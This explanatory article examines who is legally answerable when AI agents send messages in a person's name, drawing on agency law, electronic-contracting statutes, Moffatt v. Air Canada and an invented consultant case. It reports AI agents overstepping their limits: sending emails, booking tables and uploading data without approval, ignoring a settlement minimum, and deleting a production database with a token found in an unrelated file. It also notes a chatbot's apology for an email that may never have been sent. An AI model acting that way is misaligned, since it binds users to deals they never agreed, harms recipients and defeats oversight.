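# Who is answerable when an AI agent communicates in a person's name

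## What does it mean for an AI agent to speak in a person's name?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that can take actions, such as sending a message, with little or no human review of each one. According to the US law firm FKKS, an agent interprets an open-ended instruction, breaks the goal into steps, and uses other tools to carry them out. If those tools include an email account or a messaging app, some of the steps will be messages to other people. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) contrasts earlier AI tools, which helped a worker word a reply to an office email, with AI agents, which can in theory read a colleague's message, work out a likely answer and send it.

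An AI agent communicates in a person's name when the recipient has good reason to believe that the message comes from that person or has her backing. The agent may send the message from her address, sign it with her name, or state that the sender is writing on her behalf.

People have long had secretaries draft their letters and brokers negotiate their sales. Agency law determines when the principal, the person someone else acts for, is bound by the result. But an "agent" in agency law is a person or a company. *Agents Aren’t Agents*, a position paper on how far those rules fit AI, points out that an AI system cannot form an agreement, hold property or forfeit a licence. A person or an organisation therefore has to answer for whatever an AI agent sends, and there is usually more than one candidate.

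### What personal AI agents can send in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, three large AI companies began offering personal AI agents to consumers. Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, released Muse in the United States on 8 September. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, it sends email, fills in web forms and negotiates for its user, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed on 29 September with agents called dots. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, reports that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps. He also repeats OpenAI's story of an early tester whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, joined them in October with Duet, according to Shao (2026) in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal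 AI assistant race with Duet*. A day before Shao's report, *Fortune* reported that over 10 million people had used Muse, according to Mark Zuckerberg.

On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to its $20-a-month plan worldwide, and its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland to the places where they are available. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that dots will soon have their own email addresses, so a user can copy one into a thread and leave it to find a meeting time. Unlike a message from the user's own address, a message from a dot's address gives the recipient at least some reason to ask who is writing.

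AI agents also send messages through channels other than email. OpenClaw, the open-source agent on which Meta modelled Muse, runs on a schedule and sends messages for its user through WhatsApp, Slack, Discord and other platforms (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). Duet works with more than 6,000 connectors and plugins, including Gmail, Slack and the signing service Docusign.

The big consumer products ask the user before they send a message. Anthropic's *Claude Duet* shows the software drafting an email to an investor and then asking the user, "Send from you?" Meta says Muse checks with its user before it sends an email, and the user chooses whether it may only read the mailbox or also send from it. But Paul (2026), in *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*, reports that Meta employees who tested Muse saw it upload sensitive information without permission, so such checks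 may not always hold. Some AI agents require explicit confirmation before they act, while others act alone once the user has configured them. FKKS considers this difference enormously important for authority and liability.

### A consultant and her mailbox

In an invented case that illustrates these differences, a freelance consultant has finished a project for a company. The company refuses to pay her last invoice, for $18,000, because it says the work was late. She is also halfway through a project for a second client and has applied for a permanent job. Short of time, she connects an AI agent to her mailbox, lets it read and send email, and asks it to get the invoice paid, keep the second client up to date and move the job application along.

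Within a week, three messages have gone out from her address, signed with her name. The opposing party learns that she will accept $12,000 if the money arrives by Friday. The client learns that her next report will be ten days late. The prospective employer receives answers to its questions about her experience, with a sample of her work attached.

Existing products already come close to doing all of this. *Agents Aren't Agents* illustrates how AI agents adapt with the example of debt collection software that softens its message after the recipient responds defensively.

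### Who reads the message before it goes out

The offer to settle for $12,000 could have reached the opposing party in four ways, and the consultant would have played a different part in each.

She may have sent a *reviewed draft*, meaning that the AI agent wrote the offer and she read it, perhaps changed the figure, and sent it. Yao calls the causal chain here short and transparent because the model only supplies wording and the user decides whether to send it. The offer is hers in much the same way as a letter typed by her secretary.

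Or she may have sent an *unread draft*, meaning that the AI agent put the offer in front of her and she approved it without reading it. The two cases look the same to the opposing party, and may look the same in a log of her approvals. Approving without reading is tempting because checking drafts is dull. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026), a technology writer who has AI agents sort his inbox, still turns down every reply they draft, partly because he wants to know what they are telling people in his name. He also finds reviewing the drafts tedious. A user with less patience or more email may use the drafts without reviewing them.

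Under a *standing instruction*, nobody reads the message before it is sent. The consultant has told the AI agent in advance to chase any invoice that is thirty days overdue and to accept two thirds of the sum if the other side pays quickly. She chose the kind of message without seeing this one, so she controls it through the wording of her instruction. Most people word such instructions loosely. "Get the invoice paid" may or may not cover a $6,000 discount, and Yao observes that ordinary language about the scope of a permission can be read either way in such cases.

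The last possibility is an *unprompted message*, where the AI agent itself decides that someone should hear from the user. Suppose the consultant had asked only for a tidy inbox, but the AI agent found an angry note from the company's accounts department and replied with an offer. *Agents Aren't Agents* uses "initiative" for software that triggers itself on events in this way. Developers present initiative as a selling point. OpenAI, for example, advertises that dots find ways to help "before you ask". In OpenAI's own example, however, a dot that notices a price drop suggests a refund request but starts it only once the user approves.

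The line between a standing instruction and an unprompted message is blurry, because even a goal as broad as "keep my work moving" is a kind of instruction. A workable test is whether the user could have predicted roughly what kind of message would be sent and roughly who would receive it. The consultant probably could have predicted the reminder about the invoice, but she could not have predicted the reply to the accounts department.

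*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, offers a finer scale, sorting AI agents into five levels by the user's role. As *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarises the scheme, the user at the lowest level is an operator who directs every action. Near the top, the user is an approver, whom the agent involves only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs approval. At the highest level, the user is an observer with access to activity logs and an emergency off switch.

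The scale is useful for describing products but less useful for deciding who should answer for a particular email. A user at the approver level may have read the message carefully or approved it without reading it, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" as an open problem. Asking who read the message captures that difference. It also works when one AI agent is used in all four ways in a single week. The consultant may rewrite Monday's letter, approve Tuesday's without reading it and be asleep when Wednesday's goes out. Yao likewise uses his categories to classify stages of an interaction, not whole incidents.

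### The parties

The consultant is the *user*, the person in whose name the AI agent communicates. The opposing party, the client and the employer are *recipients*. They did not choose the AI agent, cannot see its settings, and may act on what they read. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that an AI agent that issues confirmations or makes representations can lead other people to rely on those statements. Paul makes the related point that access to real data raises the stakes for recipients as well as users.

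The *deployer* is whoever puts the AI agent to work and gives it access. In the example that is the consultant again, but the user and the deployer are often different parties. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes AI agents that a team shares. Whoever sets one up decides what tools and data it can use and when it needs approval for sensitive steps, such as sending an email. An employee's name could then appear under a message that the agent sent using settings her employer chose. *Agents Aren’t Agents* discusses a hypothetical literary agency that has AI agents pitch new authors to hundreds of publishers. In that case, the author is the user and the agency is the deployer.

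The *developer* is the company that builds the AI model or the finished product. There may be several developers, since one company can train the model, another host it, and a third add its own instructions and tools. Each of them shapes what the recipient reads. The developer's instructions can also override the user's for safety or security, so a user never has quite as much control over an AI agent as an employer has over a secretary.

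### What "answerable" covers

Being answerable for a message means having to explain it and bear its consequences. These consequences come from different people or institutions, and a single message can lead to several.

The most immediate consequence is a deal. If the company accepts the offer, the consultant may have lost $6,000. That depends on whether she gave the AI agent power to settle (actual authority) or led the company to reasonably believe she had (apparent authority). The sums can be larger. Yao recounts how an AI agent, asked to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, agreed overnight to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs.

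A message can also do harm without making any deal, and whoever is harmed may seek damages. If the AI agent had told the client that the company cheats its suppliers, the company might sue for the injury to its reputation. If the payment dispute goes to trial and a filing cites cases that do not exist, the judge can impose a sanction, which is a penalty for misconduct in the case. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* sanctioned lawyers who had filed a brief with precedents that ChatGPT made up. Separately, the body that licenses a lawyer or other professional can impose professional discipline, which can end a career even when a court would only have imposed a fine.

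A person can lose someone's trust without any formal ruling. The prospective employer can stop replying and owes the consultant no explanation. Siegler jokes that "my AI agent didn't flag this" is about to replace "the dog ate my homework" as an excuse, and recipients may well find it about as believable. Trust can suffer even when the text is harmless. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, makes this point about an innocuous email that an investor's AI assistant sent without consulting her.

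### Accountable, consenting, informed

Arguments about AI agents often conflate three questions that can each have a different answer: who is accountable for the message, who had to consent before it was sent, and who had to be told that AI was involved.

Suppose, for example, that the work sample the AI agent picked for the prospective employer was a report the consultant had written for her current client. Her contract with that client forbids her to share its documents without written permission, and the employer's application form asks candidates to declare any use of AI. The consultant is accountable, at least in the first instance, because she gave the AI agent her mailbox and the email carries her name. She lacked the client's consent to share the report, and she had to tell the employer about the use of AI.

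Meeting one of these obligations does not meet the others. If she had declared the AI agent on the form, the client could still complain that she had broken the contract. If the client had given permission, she would still have owed the employer an honest declaration. Even with both the declaration and the permission, she would remain accountable for any false claim about her experience in the covering email.

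Her own consent is narrower than it may seem when she clicks "connect". Vogel argues that permission to read an inbox should not automatically become permission to send from it. The consultant also cannot consent for the people she writes or talks to. FKKS explains that the California Invasion of Privacy Act prohibits recording private communications without the consent of all parties, and that plaintiffs have already used it to sue over AI note-taking tools. OpenAI is now working on dots that take notes in live meetings, according to Keverenge. If the consultant brings one to a confidential call with the opposing party in California, she may need the consent of people who never chose to deal with an AI agent.

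## When is a person bound by what their AI agent says?

In the United States, a message that an AI agent sends in a user's name will probably bind her in most cases, even if she told the agent not to send anything like it. The main exception is when the recipient knew, or should have known, that she did not mean it. Courts have barely tested this view, and lawyers reach it in two ways. Some treat the AI agent as a tool, like a fax machine, while others borrow the rules for human agents.

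The choice of route can matter in a larger version of the consultant's dispute. The company now owes her $40,000 and says the work was poor. She tells the AI agent to settle for no less than $30,000. The company emails an offer of $22,000, and the AI agent accepts it from her address, under her name. If that email binds her, she gets $8,000 less than the lowest amount she was willing to take.

### If a human assistant had accepted

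Suppose first that the consultant had given the job to a human assistant. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that courts often follow, agency begins when one person (the principal) shows that she wants another (the agent) to act on her behalf and under her control, and the other agrees. A recipient who claims that this relationship existed has to show both the agreement and the right of control. Paying someone does not by itself create an agency relationship. *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, by the Restatement's lead drafter, DeMott, gives the example of *Batzel v. Smith*, in which a sponsor had paid $8,000 to the operator of a website who posted an email accusing a woman of owning looted paintings. The sponsor was not answerable for the post because it had no right to control what the operator published.

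An agent binds the principal when she has *actual authority*, meaning that she reasonably believes, from the principal's words or conduct, that the principal wants her to take the step in question. Actual authority also covers steps that are necessary or incidental to the principal's aims, according to the Restatement's section 2.02, which Open Casebook reproduces. Desai and Riedl (2026) give an example in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, in which an assistant must get a document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. She picks a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. She probably has authority to spend the money, because the job is urgent and nobody has mentioned a budget.

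The consultant's assistant had no such latitude. "No less than $30,000" has only one sensible meaning, so the assistant had no actual authority to accept $22,000. If the consultant had said "get what you can, I need the money this month", the company would have a decent case that the assistant did have that authority.

It would still have to prove what the consultant said in private, and a principal who regrets a deal has a motive to deny having authorised it. DeMott suspects that some cases decided on *apparent authority* are of this kind. Apparent authority depends on what the recipient reasonably believed, and that belief must come from something the principal said or did, so an agent cannot create it just by claiming to have it. *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, requires the recipient to prove that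 the principal's words or acts caused the belief, that the recipient relied on it to its detriment, and that the reliance was justified. The Restatement's definition does not mention detriment, so the recipient's burden may depend on the court. A New York instruction in materials from the New York State Bar Association (2020) adds that anyone dealing with an agent must make reasonable efforts to find out the actual scope of the agent's authority.

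Whether a principal is bound depends heavily on the principal's own conduct, as one case that DeMott discusses shows. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, a man emailed a railway company from an address at recoveryexpress.com and bought scrap railcars for $115,757.36. His cheque bounced. Recovery Express had given him the email address, but he held no position there, and the court refused to make it pay. The judge reasoned that if a company email address were enough to show authority, even a night watchman who had one could sign the same contracts as the president.

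The principal lost in the older case, *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* Edison's company sent a representative to hire singers for recitals that promoted its records. It told him to offer only pay that depended on each recital's takings, but he hired the singers on the normal unconditional terms. The company had to honour the contracts because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual restriction.

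The $30,000 minimum is a private restriction like Edison's. If the consultant had told the company "my assistant will sort this out with you", the company could reasonably assume the assistant was free to agree a figure, and the $22,000 deal would stand. If the assistant had only arranged phone calls, the company's position would be closer to that of the railway in *CSX*.

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes the Restatement's definition, under which the approved act takes effect as if the agent had had actual authority. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, the principal must have consciously decided to approve the act, with full knowledge of the relevant events, so the recipient must show more than the principal's failure to complain.

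Suppose the company pays $22,000 into the consultant's account. If she has read the emails and keeps the money, a court may infer that she accepted the deal. If she thinks it is a first instalment of the $40,000, she has not ratified anything. DeMott's *Ratification* describes *Siener v. Zeff*, in which a lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a state bar fund for cheated clients, and the insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping the fund's payment. The court would not accept this without further investigation of the facts, because nothing the client had signed linked that payment to approval of the deal.

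Silence can amount to approval, for example if the consultant let several earlier deals stand without comment. Even without ratification, she may lose the right to object if she knows the company believes the settlement is valid and doesn't correct it, and the company then relies on that belief to its detriment. The rules also have to deal with principals who wait on purpose. DeMott compares the right to ratify to an option, because the principal can see how the market moves before deciding whether to accept the deal.

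The recipient may not even know there is a principal. Suppose the consultant asks her assistant to hire a meeting room for at most $500, and the assistant books one for $700 in her own name. The consultant is an *undisclosed principal*. Under the Restatement, the consultant cannot rely on the private $500 limit if the venue would reasonably have believed the assistant could spend more, had it known whom she worked for. The venue can also hold the assistant to the contract because, as Desai and Riedl explain, it could assess only the assistant's ability to pay. An assistant who does not want to be liable therefore has a reason to say whom she works for.

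### Why software is not a legal agent

An AI agent can do a human assistant's work, but it cannot be an agent in the legal sense, because it cannot consent, owe an employer loyalty or pay damages. DeMott holds that software cannot be a principal either, and Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency law that software is not an agent even when it acts as a go-between.

*Agents Aren't Agents* also rejects a workaround that treats the company providing the AI agent as the legal agent and the software as its *subagent*, which is someone an agent appoints to do part of the job. A subagent must answer personally to the principal and put her interests ahead of the appointing agent's. Software can do neither, because it has no assets and the provider can overrule the user.

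So if an AI agent had booked the $700 room under its own name, the venue could not sue the agent and would have to find the user.

DeMott instead treats the software as an instrument of the person who uses it, like a typewriter or a calculator. This is harder on the user than the law of human agents. An employer is generally not liable for what an employee does on a "frolic", an outing of his own that has nothing to do with the job. DeMott denies that a malfunctioning program can go on a frolic, even if it fails in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated. The same reasoning removes most of the argument about authority, because an instrument such as a fax machine has no authority to exceed. When a human assistant exceeds her authority, the company dealing with her has to prove that it had good reason to trust her.

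### The statutes on automated contracts

US legislators adopted the tool view before AI agents existed. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that acts or responds independently, without a person reviewing what it does. Under the official comments, an electronic agent is a tool, and whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results.

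Under section 14 of the statute, two electronic agents can form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human being, as when the company's manager negotiates with the consultant's AI agent. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* enacts these rules in almost identical words. Under these rules, there can be a contract even if nobody meant to make one at that moment. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming the machine and putting it to use.

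Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributed to a person if it was her act, and her acts include those of her electronic agent. One of the drafters' examples is a computer that issues a purchase order in its owner's name when stock runs low.

That computer follows a fixed rule, whereas the consultant's AI agent disregarded one. The drafters wrote that electronic agents might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. A user who wants to escape an AI agent's deal could rely on this comment, but the argument is limited because the rest of the statute is based on the assumption that some person is responsible for every message. UETA also covers only parties who have agreed to deal electronically, although a court can infer that agreement from an exchange of emails. The ordinary law of contract and mistake still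 applies.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly prevents anyone from challenging a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it. But the agent's action must be "legally attributable to the person to be bound", a condition the software vendor TinyFish quotes from the Act. Whether this particular acceptance counts as the consultant's therefore depends on other law.

The newest text of this kind is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024. It has no force in a country until that country enacts it. The model law explicitly covers systems that can respond differently to the same input, as AI models often do. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to decide whose act an automated message is. If they have not agreed, the message counts as the act of the person who used the system to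 send messages. In its guide to the model law, UNCITRAL (2025) suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

Under the same article, a user cannot disown a message merely because its content was unexpected. But UNCITRAL separates attribution, which identifies the person behind a message, from liability, which depends on the rest of the law.

### The $22,000 email

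On the tool view, the company has a simple case against the consultant. The acceptance came from her account, through software she had connected and told to negotiate. The company could not see her instruction setting a $30,000 minimum. Legally, she is in much the same position as if she had typed $22,000 when she meant to type $32,000.

A court reasoning by analogy with human agents would first ask whether the AI agent had actual authority, and the consultant would win on that question. This is true even though her settings allowed the agent to send any email. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) stresses that technical permission to act does not establish legal authority to act.

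Apparent authority is less favorable to her. She let the software write from her own address and sign her name, a much stronger signal than the bare company address in *CSX*. The doctrine fits awkwardly because the company had every reason to think that the consultant herself was writing, so it did not misjudge an assistant's powers. But a court that applied the doctrine would probably still hold her to the $22,000.

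The answer could change if the email ended with "sent by my AI assistant". The company would then know it was dealing with software, and a court reasoning by analogy would ask what the consultant had led the company to believe about the software's powers. If she had honoured two earlier deals that the AI agent made with the same company, the company could reasonably expect her to honour a third. If the AI agent had previously only fixed meeting times, the New York instruction on reasonable efforts would count against the company, because it could have checked with a single phone call. On a strict tool view the label matters less, although under UETA courts are still to consider the context of a message when they decide its effect.

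On either route, the consultant will struggle to escape the deal if she reads the exchange the next morning, says nothing and keeps the money. Her conduct may not technically be ratification. In the case that the American Law Institute reports, the Ninth Circuit held that five defendants could not ratify an unlawful text message, because the firm that sent it had neither been their agent nor claimed to be. Software cannot be an agent at all, so a strict court might refuse to call her conduct ratification, but it could reach the same result by treating it as her own acceptance of the offer.

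Her best remaining argument is mistake. UETA's special rule on errors protects the other side. A customer who types 100 instead of 10 when ordering from a seller's electronic agent can cancel if the software gave no chance to correct the slip and the customer reports it promptly, returns what was received and has not benefited from it. The official comment calls an error by the electronic agent itself a "system error" and leaves it to the general law.

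Under the general law, a party who alone was mistaken can usually escape a contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake and she did not bear the risk of it. The consultant would have trouble meeting either condition. She chose to let software accept offers that she would not see, so a court may well decide that she bore the risk. And the $22,000 figure would not have alerted the company to a mistake, because 55% of a disputed debt looks like an ordinary compromise.

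She would have a stronger case if she had personally written to the company that afternoon, "I will not take less than $30,000", and the acceptance of $22,000 had arrived at three in the morning, forty seconds after the offer. She would also have a stronger case if the AI agent had accepted $220. A company that hurried to take advantage of either email would have a weak claim, because it would have had reason to know of the mistake and could not reasonably have believed that anyone had authority to agree to such a deal.

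Under article 8 of the UN model law, which is optional, the company could not rely on the acceptance if two conditions were both met. The consultant could not reasonably have expected the acceptance, and the company knew or should have known that she did not expect it. The afternoon email would probably satisfy the second condition, but the first could become harder to meet over time. Writing about liability for harm, Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions put deployers on notice. If courts applied the same reasoning to contracts, a user could hardly claim that she had no reason to expect her AI agent to ignore a limit.

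### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia made the best-known ruling on whether a business is bound by what its software tells people. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong, and the chatbot linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

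Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", as Desai and Riedl quote the decision. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument in February 2024. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that Moffatt, the customer, did not have to check one page against another. The argument would have been weak even if a human employee had given the information, since employers are regularly liable for what their staff tell customers.

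The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. The tribunal did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract. The ruling would therefore help the company enforce a $22,000 settlement less directly than it would help a client who lost money because the consultant's AI agent gave him false information.

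The decision is also a weak precedent. The tribunal hears claims of up to C$5,000, and its decisions do not bind courts, even in British Columbia. The chatbot only answered questions, whereas an AI agent with access to a mailbox can make and accept offers.

Higher courts have added little so far. In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues still cited *Moffatt* to support the claim that deployers are responsible for their software, alongside one American ruling, *Mobley v. Workday*, which concerns AI in hiring. One possible reason is that the sums are often too small to fight over. Some businesses also pay without going to court. Desai and Riedl mention the head of an online company who honoured the wrong prices that its AI tools had quoted to customers.

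### How far the comparison with human agents goes

Some writers would stop treating programs as tools and make them actual legal agents. An article in Communications of the ACM argued that this would protect both the people who use sophisticated programs and those who deal with them, because both could rely on a large body of settled law. This approach would appeal to the consultant because it would give her $30,000 limit some legal effect.

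But releasing a principal from an unauthorised deal is acceptable partly because the recipient has someone else to pursue. Desai and Riedl point out that a human agent who exceeds her authority can become liable for the deal herself. If the consultant could escape the settlement because her AI agent had exceeded its authority, the company would have nobody to sue except perhaps the developer. That is a strong reason to leave the loss with the user, who at least chose the software and wrote its instructions.

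The comparison also fails between the user and the software, because agency law disciplines human agents by threatening their income and reputation, and software has neither. Kolt (2026) finds agency law useful for identifying the problems that AI agents create, such as how much discretion to give them and whose interests they serve, but doubts that the usual remedies will work on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. *Agents Aren't Agents* goes further and warns that the comparison itself does harm, because it encourages users to believe that the software owes them loyalty, although it also follows its developers' rules. Complete obedience to the user would not solve this, since the software would then carry out illegal or harmful orders.

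Desai and Riedl take a more practical approach, using agency law as a list of harms and looking to engineering for ways to avoid them. A human assistant can ignore a $30,000 minimum, but a developer can write code that blocks an AI agent from accepting less. They rely heavily on APIs, the fixed channels through which one program makes requests of another, because a seller's system can refuse an order that does not meet its conditions. This works well for their examples, buying a book and booking a trip, but less well for the consultant's settlement, because an email server will deliver a $22,000 acceptance just as it would a $30,000 one. Somebody has to build the limit into the AI agent or its mailbox and tell the company that it exists.

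In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that software has no intentions, so legal tests that depend on a state of mind cannot be applied to it. They would instead hold the people who design and use AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care. This approach suits harmful statements better than contracts. It explains the result in *Moffatt*, where the airline had been careless about what its chatbot told customers. It explains the settlement less well. The consultant may have to accept $22,000 even if she chose a reputable product and worded her instruction clearly, because contract law protects the company's reasonable reliance whether or not she was careless.

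For the recipient of an ordinary-looking email, then, the result is rarely affected by whether the law treats the AI agent as a tool or by analogy to a human agent. The difference matters more to the user afterwards. A human assistant has a duty to act only within her actual authority, and the consultant could sue an assistant who breached it for the missing $8,000. An AI agent owes the consultant no such duty and has no money, so she could recover only from the company that built or supplied it.

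## Who answers when the agent sends something nobody approved?

A person harmed by a message that nobody approved will usually pursue the user first, because the message carries her name. The user can then try to pass the loss on to whoever deployed or built the AI agent. In the United States she will often fail, because product liability law rarely covers lost money or a damaged reputation and the developer's terms limit what she can claim.

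### Three incidents from 2026

The best-supported report is about Instinct, an invite-only AI assistant. *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (The AI Downside, 2026) quotes a public post from the summer of 2026 in which the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton wrote that the assistant had "sent an innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first". She then disconnected her mailbox. The report relies on her account, but she is a named user describing her own email. Vogel, citing *Forbes*, reports that another tester, Jason Yeh, asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations and that it booked a table instead, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee.

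The evidence that ChatGPT emailed the FBI is much weaker. On 20 September, X user Katie Miller shared screenshots of a Reddit user's claim that ChatGPT had written to the FBI from a connected Gmail account without being asked. Her post drew more than 8.2 million views. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) reports no independent evidence that the email was ever sent. The chatbot appears to admit sending it in the screenshots, but this proves little because a language model can produce a convincing apology for something that never happened. The account's sent folder would be better evidence than the chatbot's admission.

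In October 2026 large US banks reported that personal AI agents were operating inside their customers' accounts. In the third incident, Vogel writes, one of these agents called a bank without authorisation to file a complaint. She names neither the bank nor the customer, and it is unclear whose authorisation was missing. Bonk (2026), in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, reports that sources at several banks described AI agents acting independently of their users' instructions. But an Axios reporter quoted in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* says that in many cases customers had given their passwords to software that the bank had not vetted. A bank may therefore call a complaint unauthorised even when the customer wanted it, for example after she told her agent to "sort out this fee with my bank".

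Incidents like these can take a long time to surface. Vogel cites a public record of 59 incidents involving AI agents since July 2025, compiled by the security firm Manifold. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59. By then the client may have cancelled the order and the developer may have updated the software several times.

### Suing the user

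None of these messages is known to have led to a lawsuit, so the following example is invented. The consultant asks her AI agent to tell her second client that the next report will be late. The agent blames the delay on her unpaid invoice and falsely adds that the company that owes her the money cheats its suppliers. It also attaches the company's confidential price list, which it found in her mailbox. The client believes the accusation and cancels a $50,000 order with the company.

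The company can sue her for defamation. Under general US law, it has to show that the statement was false and damaging, that it reached somebody else, and that she was at least negligent. The email proves that the statement reached the client. Negligence is harder to prove because she never saw the accusation. The company would have to argue that a reasonable person would not have let software email clients without checking the messages first, and it would look for evidence in her instructions, her settings and any earlier warnings. A user in Stanton's position who left the mailbox connected after the first unapproved email would have a much weaker excuse for the second.

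If the email had accused a senator instead of a company, the consultant would probably not be liable. A public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true, and a user who has not read an email cannot know or doubt what it says. The senator might argue that connecting the software at all was reckless, but that would be hard to prove against someone who bought a popular product and used it as advertised.

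The company has an easier claim over the price list. If the consultant signed a confidentiality agreement, the company needs to prove the agreement, the disclosure and the resulting loss, but generally not that she was careless. It must still show that the leaked prices caused the loss. If the client cancelled because of the accusation in the same email, the leak may have cost the company nothing.

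### Suing the deployer and the developer

If the consultant worked for a firm that had set up the AI agent for its staff, the company would sue the firm too, if only because the firm has more money. The claim could rest on the firm's own carelessness in deciding what the software could read and whether it could send messages. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, gives a similar example in which an employee asks for a draft reply to a complaint. The employer has connected the AI agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer has configured it to send without confirmation. If the reply discloses private information, the employee's request explains very little of what went wrong.

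An agent's access is often better evidence of what it can do than its instructions are. Brinsa describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent ran into a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database in about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the token allowed the deletion and the cloud platform didn't ask for a second confirmation. An employer who told an agent never to send without approval but left its send permission switched on would be in much the same position.

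*When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that defendants keep records of permissions, testing, approval steps and the exact configuration at the time of the incident. These records may also help the other side. In a simulated crisis that Vogel's organisation ran for senior executives, the mock company's records were too thin to reconstruct what its AI agent had done.

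To win a negligence claim against the developer, the company would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, that it fell short of what a reasonable developer would do, and that this failure caused the loss. Proving this would require evidence held by the developer. Test results showing that the software often sent messages without asking would help a great deal, as would complaints from earlier users. The company has neither and would have to obtain them through the court.

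A 2025 Georgia case shows how difficult such a claim can be. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling money. OpenAI won because the journalist had not believed the answer, the service warned users about errors, and Walters had not shown negligence. The company would have a stronger case than Walters on the first two points, because the client believed the email, which came from a real person's address and carried no warning, but it would still have to prove negligence.

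Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, so the company would not have to show that anyone at the developer was careless. To find a design defect, many US courts require proof that a reasonable, safer alternative existed. The company could point to a confirmation step before every email, which competing products already have. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all. In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed several claims about product design to go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about the death of a 14-year-old who had used a Character.AI chatbot. Lee and colleagues point out that the court ruled at an early stage and did not decide whether the family's allegations were true.

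The bigger obstacle is that the cancelled $50,000 order is a purely financial loss, whereas *Garcia* concerned a death. US product liability generally covers injury to people and damage to property, and leaves purely financial losses to contract law, but the company has no contract with the developer.

### What the developer's terms do to the user's claim

The consultant's contract with the developer mostly protects the developer. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for example, provided the service "as is" and capped OpenAI's liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. On a $20-a-month plan, that is $240. If the consultant has to pay the company $50,000 and such a cap holds, she recovers less than half a percent of it. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce extreme terms against consumers, but her argument for that is weaker because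 she was using the software for her business.

The cap does not bind the company, because the company never agreed to it. But the same OpenAI terms required business users to cover OpenAI's costs from other people's claims about their use of the service. If the company won against a developer with such a term, the developer could require the consultant to reimburse it. A large corporate customer can negotiate better terms, though it may not think to do so. For example, in the simulation Vogel describes, the vendor contracts did not specify who answers when an AI agent makes a mistake.

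Other terms can put a user in breach before the agent sends any email. According to The AI Downside, Instinct claims a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to store, reproduce and train AI models on its users' material. A consultant who has promised to keep a client's documents confidential may have broken that promise just by connecting her mailbox. Disconnecting it may not remedy the breach, since one tester received a summary of her inbox hours after cutting off access.

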